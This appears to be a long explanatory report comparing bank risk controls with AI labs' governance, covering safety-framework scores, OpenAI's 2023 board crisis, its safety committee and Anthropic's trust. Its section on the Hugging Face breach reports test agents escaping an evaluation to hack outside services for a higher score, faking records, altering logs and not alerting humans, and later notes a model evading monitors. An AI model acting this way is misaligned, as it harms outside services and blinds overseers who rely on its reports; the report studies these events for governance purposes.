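*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the Senate investigators' 2011 report, was less flattering to Goldman. It concluded that the bank had set out to profit from the collapse by betting against mortgages, and had unloaded its own risky assets onto clients. The hearing record of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations lists an internal summary of the December meeting that included the line "let's be aggressive distributing things". Viniar replied that the buyers had wanted the investments at the price offered. Both accounts agree that Goldman decided early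 to get rid of the risk, but they differ on whether it then bet on a crash and on how fairly it treated the buyers.

Goldman's position in December 2006 was within its limits, so no rule forced anyone to act. Lehman exceeded its limits and carried on. The difference seems to lie in what senior people saw and what they could do about it. Viniar saw losses at current market prices every day and had enough authority to call in the traders and question them. Lehman had moved into assets that rarely traded, so there were often no daily market prices to show its losses. When Antoncic objected, she was arguing from estimates against executives who saw the downturn as a chance to overtake their rivals.

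Goldman's choice was also cheaper. It could still find buyers in early 2007, and each sale reduced its exposure to a market where it was already losing money. Viniar didn't have to persuade anyone to give up a profit to protect outsiders, some of whom ended up with the losses. A lab's finance chief won't see a trading loss when a model mainly endangers outsiders, so the lab would need to report some other figure, such as a daily count of serious misuse, to an executive who can stop a release.

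## How much of the bank model have AI labs adopted?

Judging by their published safety policies, AI labs have adopted only parts of the bank model. A few have a board committee or a senior officer responsible for AI risk, but most don't commit to having internal auditors check their safety work. Since 2022, researchers have proposed that labs adopt the rest.

### Who would do what at a lab

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, described how AI companies could use the three lines model. A lab could use it, for example, when it wants to release an AI model that writes software well and might therefore help intruders break into computers.

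The researcher leading the project would be responsible for its risks, as the head of a bond desk is at a bank. Her team would look for ways people could misuse the model, estimate how likely and serious each one is, and add safeguards such as further training or limits on who gets access. Above her, one top executive, such as the chief scientist, would answer for the risks of all the lab's research. Schuett advises against splitting that duty between executives because it can dilute responsibility.

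The second line would be a risk team under a chief risk officer, with help from lawyers and compliance staff. They would supply expertise the researchers lack and question the results. They might object that the researchers had tested whether the model helps amateurs but not whether it helps skilled hackers. The chief risk officer would report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

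Schuett would generally not make a lab's safety researchers the second line of defense, because such teams rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk.

Internal auditors would later check whether the project team ran the tests it reported and whether anyone answered the risk team's objection, and they would report to the board's audit committee. In 2022 the big technology companies all seemed to have internal auditors, but these auditors often neglected AI's risks to society. Smaller research labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind usually had no audit team.

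Schuett found no high-quality study showing that the three lines model reduces risk, although most large companies use it. The evidence for internal audit alone is slightly better. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. But managers' impressions are weak evidence. The Dodd-Frank studies also suggest that a lab could copy the whole structure and gain little.

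### What auditors could add, and what they would cost

Schuett (2023) argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that a board needs information from both the chief risk officer, who tells the directors how large the risk is, and the head of audit, who tells them how much to trust that assessment.

At a lab, auditors could look for dangerous abilities that nobody has tested for. They could attend the meetings where staff discuss test results, challenge conclusions that seem too reassuring, and check whether the lab follows its own safety framework. If the framework requires a pause when safeguards are inadequate, staff have a strong reason to judge them adequate, because a pause would be expensive. An engineer whose boss has told her to keep quiet about a fault could go to the auditors, who could report it to the board.

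Schuett acknowledges that audits would slow a lab down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released its GPT-4 model in 2023. Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of the methods, and that fixing them and repeating the tests could have added weeks or months. He argues that the delay might have been in the company's interest, since Google's parent lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But anyone watching could see Bard's mistakes, so the example is weak evidence about faults that mainly endanger outsiders.

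Senior managers can also win auditors over informally, regardless of whom the auditors report to, so Schuett suggests using outside auditors as well. Few people know both auditing and AI, so he also suggests that labs train some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the practical choices. Auditors can examine the model itself, the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring, or how people make decisions about it. Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but is expensive, and the findings soon go out of date as users discover new ways around the safeguards. Auditing decisions is cheaper and the findings last longer, but it can miss technical failures. For example, before its data breach in 2017, the credit-reporting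 company Equifax had written policies and lists of its risks, yet it had left a known security hole open.

Staffing involves a similar compromise. A lab's own auditors know the company and can work inside its security systems, but outsiders may not trust a lab that audits itself. An outside firm looks more independent, but the lab would have to share secrets with it. Gomez and colleagues consider a mixed arrangement the most flexible, with the lab employing a head of audit who brings in specialists when needed. The arrangement can also change as a company grows, as it did at the British online bank Monzo, which outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

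Auditors normally have access to everything. This is hard to allow at a lab because a thief who obtained a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could run it without the lab's safeguards. Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms, monitored sessions and different levels of access. OpenAI did something like this when it gave the testing organisation Apollo Research limited access to the internal reasoning of two models. Auditors who see only written policies can confirm that a control exists but not that it works, so they should tell the board that they can offer only limited assurance.

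Banks and other companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit's findings could be three models out of date before the next audit. They suggest auditing decision-making annually, since it changes slowly, and adding rapid reviews, lasting six to eight weeks, after an incident. Automated checks could run continuously on the lab's systems. Their advice comes from auditing practice in other industries rather than from results at labs.

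### What companies have promised in writing

The most detailed comparison of companies' commitments is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. It scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. A framework scored zero on a criterion it didn't mention, 50 per cent for a moderately detailed commitment with important gaps, and 100 per cent for an exemplary one. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm promises. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency.

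The median score for governance was 20 per cent. Anthropic came first with 49 per cent, followed by the Emirati company G42 with 38 and OpenAI with 35. Microsoft scored 25 per cent, xAI 16, Meta 15 and Google DeepMind 12. The controls that banks rely on were mostly missing:

| Bank control | Highest score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Board risk committee | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Anthropic 25%, nine at 10% or below |
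| Executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Three at 25%, eight at zero |
| Risk committee of executives | G42, 90% | Meta 25%, Amazon 10%, nine at zero |
| Central risk team | NVIDIA, 50% | Naver 25%, Magic 10%, nine at zero |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Two at 25%, two at 10%, seven at zero |

No company had a central team coordinating all its work on AI risk. NVIDIA scored highest because it mentions teams with the authority to intervene, but it doesn't specify their roles.

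Companies did much better at describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50 per cent on this. But seven scored 10 per cent or less on assigning someone to challenge management's decisions.

Even where labs score highly, their arrangements fall short of the bank model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety framework, also approves decisions to train or release models. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether that puts the officer in the first or second line of defence. An officer who approves a model may be as reluctant to criticise it later as a bank's risk officer is to criticise a loan they voted for. OpenAI scored 90 per cent for having an advisory committee, the Safety Advisory Group, but only 50 per cent for challenge, because OpenAI's leaders can make decisions without the group.

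Outside audits were more common than internal ones. G42 promised annual audits of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic promised a similar review about once a year, covering only whether staff had followed the procedures and not whether the procedures had kept risk down.

A company that combined the best governance commitments from all 12 frameworks would score 75 per cent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the practices exist but most companies haven't adopted them. But G42 and Naver don't compete with the leading labs to build the most capable models, and they may find it easier to promise strict controls because they face less pressure to use them.

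### How far to trust the scores

These scores measure published commitments, and a company's practice may be better or worse. Meta and Amazon scored zero on internal audit because their frameworks give internal auditors no stated role in AI safety, although big technology companies seem to have such auditors. xAI promised in its framework to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them.

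A high score also doesn't show that a control is effective. A company can score well for having a risk officer even if the officer is badly paid and easy to dismiss, and the more favourable banking studies found that rank and pay mattered. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. The scores are already dated. Anthropic's, for example, is for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

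A newer scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using company documents, research and a survey, with evidence up to early June 2026. For governance and accountability, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+, while xAI failed. Three of the four indicators behind these grades are about whistleblowing, so the grades are weak evidence about risk officers or auditors.

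In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still asking three of the largest AI developers to adopt basic parts of the bank model. In its index, it urged Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and set up independent audits, and said it was unclear which internal body could stop a release without the executives' agreement. It asked OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and Meta to arrange audits of its safety framework.

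A White House body called the SI Force has given leading AI developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. These auditors can't fully replace internal ones. Schuett (2022) pointed out that outsiders may lack context, that companies may withhold sensitive information from them, and that an audit usually covers only one point in time.

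### Can AI risk have a limit?

Banks' risk staff can object to a trade because it breaks a limit, such as the bond desk's $20 million. AI labs could copy the staff and committees from banking and still have no equivalent limit.

AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) argues that AI labs can borrow from finance, where risk also changes quickly and a trading firm can lose millions in seconds. Financial firms give each type of risk a named owner, and the owners meet regularly to compare threats. A lab could do the same for hacking, biological weapons and discrimination. The article treats finance as only a partial model. It also recommends cybersecurity methods for dealing with hostile users, and environmental risk assessment for harm that falls on society instead of the company.

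*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares AI labs with industries that set numerical limits on risk. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a plant to pose a risk of death above one in 10,000 per year. Labs' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for a model's capabilities instead. Crossing such a threshold shows that harm is possible, but not how likely it is or how that likelihood depends on who is trying to cause it.

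Some companies quantify the harm. xAI's framework refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's refers to thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But Stelling and colleagues found that no company specified what probability it would accept for a harm of a given size.

A lab that did so would struggle to check whether it was within its limit. Suppose it accepts a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident costing more than $500 million. The lab has a 95 per cent chance of going five years without such an accident if the true risk is 1 per cent, and a 77 per cent chance if the true risk is 5 per cent. The board would therefore learn very little from five years without one, whereas a bank can check its estimates against trading results every day.

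Limits on safeguards are easier to test. A lab could require that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to get around a model's safeguards succeed. In 1,000 attempts, testers would expect about 10 successes if the true rate were 1 per cent and about 50 if it were 5 per cent, so they could easily tell the two rates apart. Yet no company scored above 10 per cent for setting numerical limits of this kind. Although such a limit would cover only the attacks that testers thought to try and wouldn't measure how much harm a successful attack could do, it would give a risk officer something definite to enforce.

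Many developers instead judge a model by how much risk it adds compared with something else, such as their own previous model or a rival's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed. If each lab allows itself to release a model up to 10 per cent riskier than its rival's latest, the risk could be 2.6 times as high after ten releases, without any lab breaking the rule. Lehman's executives at least had to raise their limit openly, whereas this one would rise with each release without anyone deciding to raise it.

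These problems weaken the case for copying banks' limits more than the case for copying their risk officers and auditors. Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos helped to score the frameworks and also co-wrote *Open Problems*, so the two positions are compatible. An auditor can find out whether staff skipped a test without knowing the probability of a catastrophe, and a risk officer can refuse a release because the evidence is poor.

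Without a numerical limit, the risk officer may have to prove that a release is dangerous, whereas at a bank the head of the desk has to justify going over the limit. A lab could put the burden of proof on the project team by requiring a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the model is safe enough, and letting the risk officer reject the case. Google DeepMind's framework already uses safety cases. In the version that Stelling and colleagues scored, however, the company had replaced the names of its three oversight councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

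## Can OpenAI's board stop the company?

OpenAI tied for the highest score among 12 companies for its board's safety committee, which has the legal power to halt a release. In November 2023 the company's directors used an even stronger power when they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but within five days he was back and most of them were leaving. OpenAI has since changed its legal structure and strengthened the safety committee's legal basis. The committee has asked for at least two delays, but it is not publicly known to have overruled Altman.

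### Five days in November 2023

In 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. Three of its six members worked at the company: Altman, the president, Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, came from outside. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, set out what happened:

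- **17 November:** The board dismissed Altman at a meeting without Brockman, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned as president the same day. Mira Murati, the technology chief, became interim chief executive.
- **18 November:** News outlets reported that the board wanted both men back, under pressure from investors and staff.
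- **19 November:** Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, replaced Murati.
- **20 November:** Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research lab there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned.
- **22 November:** Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board. Of the directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo stayed, alongside Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

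The directors didn't need investors' permission to dismiss Altman. Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. But it had only a right to approve some transactions and didn't control the board, according to Lopatto and Field's (2026) live coverage of a later trial.

Microsoft's influence came from its offer to hire OpenAI's staff. Employees who resign in protest usually give up a salary and may achieve nothing, but OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave at little risk because, according to their letter, Microsoft had promised every one of them a job. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he made the offer to keep OpenAI, and Microsoft's investment in it, from collapsing (reported by California Insider). Even Murati, the board's first choice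 to replace Altman, signed the letter.

The directors could legally have refused to resign. But if everyone who signed had left, they would have controlled a company with about 30 employees. Many of the staff also held shares that would have lost much of their value.

### A safety dispute or a breakdown of trust?

Stokel-Walker reported that an outside review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. On this reading, the crisis didn't test whether the board could hold back a dangerous product, because the directors weren't trying to do so. Murati's evidence at the trial fits this finding. She said her concern was that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)).

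Others saw a conflict over OpenAI's purpose. Fan and Nguyen cite a source who said that Altman and Brockman favoured selling products, while Sutskever and his allies favoured the nonprofit's mission. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that doubts were growing about whether the nonprofit's board was really overseeing the business, when the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher". The staff letter rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to consider safety, so its signatories evidently saw that argument as part of the dispute.

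These readings are compatible, because directors who can't trust the chief executive can't judge whether he is releasing models safely. The review is probably better evidence of what triggered the dismissal, since McCauley had her own vote to defend, but her testimony helps explain why a problem of trust could also be a problem for safety.

The staff's threat would have been just as powerful if the board had acted purely on safety grounds, though more employees might have sided with directors who could point to a dangerous model and publish the test results. The board's brief statement about candour gave employees little reason to support it. McCauley testified that directors, meanwhile, heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup".

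### What witnesses said under oath

The trial was over a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a rival lab. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the charity's mission in order to enrich insiders. In May 2026 the jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU's *Live updates* (2026)). The verdict was about Musk's legal claims, so it doesn't settle whether the board could control the company.

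Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified for Musk's side about the Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that reviewed models. She said the model in question hadn't posed a huge risk, but the company needed safety processes "we know are being followed reliably" (TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*). Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she also said that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's lab, xAI.

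Campbell's concern about process matters even if that model was harmless. If staff can skip a review when the risk is small, someone has to decide which risks are small, and that may be the person who wants to launch.

The trial also showed how much money safety staff can have at stake. Josh Achiam, who joined OpenAI as a safety researcher and is now its chief futurist, holds millions of dollars in company shares and has sold more than $10 million worth, Lopatto and Field reported. In the earlier example, a much smaller stake changed the choice of a safety officer with a veto. This doesn't mean that shares changed Achiam's judgment. He also testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" in front of 50 or 60 colleagues for challenging a plan that Achiam thought reckless.

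### Who controls OpenAI now

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of it. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation appoints every director of the company and can remove any of them, even though a shareholder with 26 per cent of the votes could normally be outvoted on board seats. These powers make the foundation a mission guardian, a body that can override investors for the sake of the company's stated purpose.

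The foundation also has a financial interest in the company's success. If a delay cut the company's value by $10 billion, the foundation's stake would lose $2.6 billion in value, money the foundation might otherwise have spent on charity. Even directors who care only about the public could hesitate over a loss of that size. An accident that damaged the company would also reduce the stake's value, but much of the harm to outsiders would not affect it.

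OpenAI promised in its agreements with California and Delaware that safety and security decisions must come before financial considerations, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). This is a stronger obligation than the legal form of a public benefit corporation creates on its own.

When OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, Altman was a member, and its first task was to make recommendations within 90 days (OpenAI, 2024). Later that year Altman left the committee, and OpenAI announced in an update that it would become independent, with authority to delay a release. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter told O'Brien that the 2025 agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. They also added a state official who could object if OpenAI ignored those powers.

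Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings as an observer and see the information its directors receive about safety decisions. Apart from the attorney general, he is the only person named in the agreement with California. In November 2025 the committee's other three members sat on both boards, and Taylor now chairs both.

Directors who sit on both boards may hear about a risky product sooner, but they also help run the business that wants to sell it. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the overlap makes it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thought the agreement was stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

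Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. Like Kolter, he is only an observer on the company's board. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making AI systems behave as intended, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the same problem. He also advises the US government on AI testing, and the OpenAI Foundation says that in that job he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

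Christiano is the committee's second member, after Kolter, with deep technical knowledge and no seat on the company's board. If the other members are unchanged and the committee decides by majority, the two would still need to persuade one of the three directors who sit on both boards.

The committee's power to delay a release may be easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive. Staff who would resign over losing their leader might accept a six-week delay, and a competitor has less reason to offer all of them jobs. Kolter also has a career outside OpenAI, so he would lose less by giving up his seat than an employee would by being dismissed. The outside directors of 2023 didn't depend on OpenAI for their careers either, but they gave way because they couldn't run the company without its staff.

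### From a test result to a release

Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model that may be able to break into well-protected computers. The Safety Advisory Group, which draws staff from several departments, makes a recommendation, and Altman or his stand-in decides. The board's safety committee oversees major releases and can delay one until its concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI (2025).

If the advisory group recommends waiting and Altman agrees, the committee has nothing to overrule. If Altman wants to go ahead anyway, the committee needs to know what the group advised and why. According to OpenAI, company leaders brief the committee, so Altman may help decide how it hears about advice he rejected. At a bank, the chief risk officer can meet the risk committee without executives present. Kolter's access to the company's board gives him a second source of information, but management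 prepares much of what a board sees.

The advisory group could also approve a model it should have rejected, and the committee would then need people who could examine the tests themselves. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, but they work for the company rather than the committee.

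A check before release also comes too late for some dangers, because a lab runs a model many times during training and testing. The committee can require changes to safety procedures as well as halt releases, but to require changes it must first learn that the procedures are failing.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models were working as agents, so they could use software tools and take a series of actions without a person directing each one. Some broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services, Fortune (2026) reported. They were trying to get a higher score on the test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. Another was an unreleased model that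 OpenAI hasn't named and has since deactivated, Fortune (2026) reported in September.

An August investigation by METR, the outside testing organisation, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Citing the published investigations, the office of Representative Casar, a member of Congress, wrote to OpenAI that agents had also faked records of their actions and tried to alter logs, and that none had alerted a human.

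The letter also says that agents first crossed OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May, and that the company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI let the evaluations continue each time. Casar was pressing the company for answers and had no reason to be generous, but the specific dates lend the account some credibility.

If they are right, OpenAI's alarms went off before the attack but the tests continued, much as Credit Suisse's staff saw the danger from Archegos and didn't act on it. It isn't clear whether the people who saw OpenAI's alerts lacked the authority to stop the tests, or had it but judged the alerts unimportant, and the remedy depends on which is true.

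OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also says the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and hadn't covered all training and other runs in which models used tools. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its commercial products at the time would have prevented the attack, so those products had stronger safeguards than some of its own tests.

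OpenAI has since introduced a rule that makes it easier to stop work, because staff don't have to prove first that a run is dangerous. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The rule will be hard to keep if false alarms are common. If 99 out of 100 alerts turn out to be harmless and each pause interrupts expensive research, staff will be tempted to dismiss the next one quickly. An internal auditor could check how often they do so. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November.

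### Is there still a Preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. According to the summary in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams took over the team's work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, and OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a public share sale.

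OpenAI denied this. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin. The company said that its research leaders for cyber, biological and chemical risks and self-improving AI all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated the article.

In both accounts, specialists are responsible for separate risks, but the accounts differ on whether those specialists still form a team. This matters because a model could pass separate reviews for biology and hacking and still be dangerous because of its combined abilities, much as small exceptions on many trading desks can add up. Jain may combine the assessments, in which case the team's name matters less. TechCrunch reported that in February OpenAI had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness, but the statement to Constantin mentioned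 only Jain.

### What OpenAI stopped during the Astra slowdown

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company came to this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests.

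OpenAI's own pages describe several partial pauses and link the two-week one to the Hugging Face attack. Some accounts of the events in August instead give the impression that OpenAI halted Astra altogether for two weeks. According to Axios, Altman had already mentioned a pause in training by 30 July, a week before the finding about Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the most complete account of when work resumed.

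| What OpenAI paused | Reason or starting date | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Some training of models meant for release, including Astra | Hugging Face attack | After two weeks |
| Astra work that fell short of new security rules | 7 August | As each project met the rules; many still paused on 18 August |
| Largest training run, for future versions of Astra | Held back for longer after the attack | 28 August |
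| Some smaller experimental runs | Not stated | Still paused on 1 September |

OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level and released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first announcement. The company said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, but it didn't give the original launch date, so outsiders can't calculate the full delay.

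These pages all use "we" and don't name the person or committee that ordered the pauses. Altman later told TIME that OpenAI had slowed down because of research observations showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning models weren't behaving as intended (Techmeme's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's decision to pace its AI development*). His explanation suggests that management made the decision, though it doesn't rule out pressure from the committee. The framework also called for slower development until Astra had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI was therefore following a rule it had published before it knew the consequences of following it.

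OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but it gave no total. It estimated that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If OpenAI spent $100 million running models under this system, monitoring them would add about $20 million, a cost that continues after the pauses end.

The slowdown is good evidence that OpenAI can give up some speed for safety. OpenAI couldn't assume its main rival would wait, because Anthropic had said days earlier that its own safety measures were strong enough for it to carry on (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). But OpenAI had just publicly lost control of its own agents, and continuing as before would also have hurt it. Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said that "pacing buys time, not safety" and that a lab can't improvise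 a good pacing strategy in a crisis (eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*). OpenAI was writing some of its new rules while the work was on hold. It also said it was rewriting the framework itself, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The decision to release Astra is harder to judge. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, says Astra's behaviour is harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of failures in its tests didn't show that the model was reliable everywhere.

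On the same day, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) publicly asked why OpenAI had released a model that was "more prone to attempting to evade monitoring". This goes further than the system card, which says that Astra is better at evasion when instructed to try it, and less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. Still, an independent committee should examine a trade-off like this one, where a model behaves better but is harder to monitor. OpenAI's accounts of the release don't say what the committee thought of it.

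### Has the committee ever said no?

In November 2025 Kolter wouldn't tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. At the trial six months later, he testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to Lopatto and Field.

Kolter's testimony is the best available evidence that the committee does more than listen to briefings. He was under oath, although his answer also helped OpenAI by suggesting that its oversight was real. Lopatto and Field don't name the models or say how long the delays lasted. Both requests came before the Hugging Face attack, so they can't explain the pauses in July and August or the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn.

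One earlier delay in the relevant period came in July 2025, when OpenAI postponed a model whose weights it planned to publish, a week before the launch. Altman said the team needed more time for safety tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI had an unusually strong reason to wait because a company can't recall weights once other people have downloaded them. The safety committee may have asked for the delay, but Altman attributed it to the team, as The Decoder reported his announcement.

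Kolter's word "requested" also leaves doubt about the committee's power. The agreement with California lets the committee require a halt, so management should have to comply even if it disagrees. If Altman already wanted more time, he could have agreed to a formal request without giving anything up. A request that he opposed and then obeyed would be much stronger evidence of the committee's power.

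Two requests are also hard to interpret because outsiders don't know how many releases the committee reviewed. OpenAI could publish that number, the length of each delay, and whether management objected, without revealing anything useful to a hacker or a rival.

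## Can Anthropic's trust hold the company to its mission?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in what those directors decide. The trust would lose nothing if Anthropic's shares fell, unlike the OpenAI Foundation, which would lose billions of dollars on paper if a delay hurt OpenAI's value. But the trust has never publicly blocked anything, and Anthropic's founders and employees can apparently overrule it if they act together.

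### Who the trustees are

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the trust as a "purpose trust" under Delaware law. Its trustees serve the purpose of helping the company balance profit against its public mission, rather than looking after money for particular people as ordinary trustees do.

The trust has five seats. Anthropic's founders helped to select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could either protect the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Existing trustees now choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company's announcement that the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was joining. Terms last one year, so a trustee needs the other trustees' support to stay.

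Four of the trust's seats were filled in late October 2026, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. Cuéllar was no longer listed as a trustee.

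The fourth trustee is Ben Bernanke, who joined in June. He chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 crisis and when it issued its 2011 guidance on effective challenge, so he knows how risk controls can fail at a profitable company. He also knows from experience how easily experts can miss a danger, because in 2007 he said that the trouble in subprime mortgages seemed likely to be contained.

Anthropic's prospectus describes a trust whose members have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four members made a career in AI safety, though one of the first trustees, Paul Christiano, did. He now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members' expertise may be enough for choosing directors, which is the trust's main job, but is less suited to judging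 whether those directors have understood a worrying test result.

### Five kinds of share

Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 left it with five classes of share, which separate votes from money:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
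| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic planned the new founders' share partly to insulate the founders from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The share lets the founders elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Issuing more Class A stock can't dilute it, so they can keep raising money without losing control.

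Unlike the trustees, the founders have a lot of money at stake. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of them, which would leave about $4 billion. If a long delay cut the share price by a tenth, each founder would lose $2 billion on paper, including $400 million from the shares they plan to keep. Losing $400 million may not matter much to someone with $4 billion, but the founders may also care about the charities, which would receive $1.6 billion less from each founder.

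### The trust against the founders

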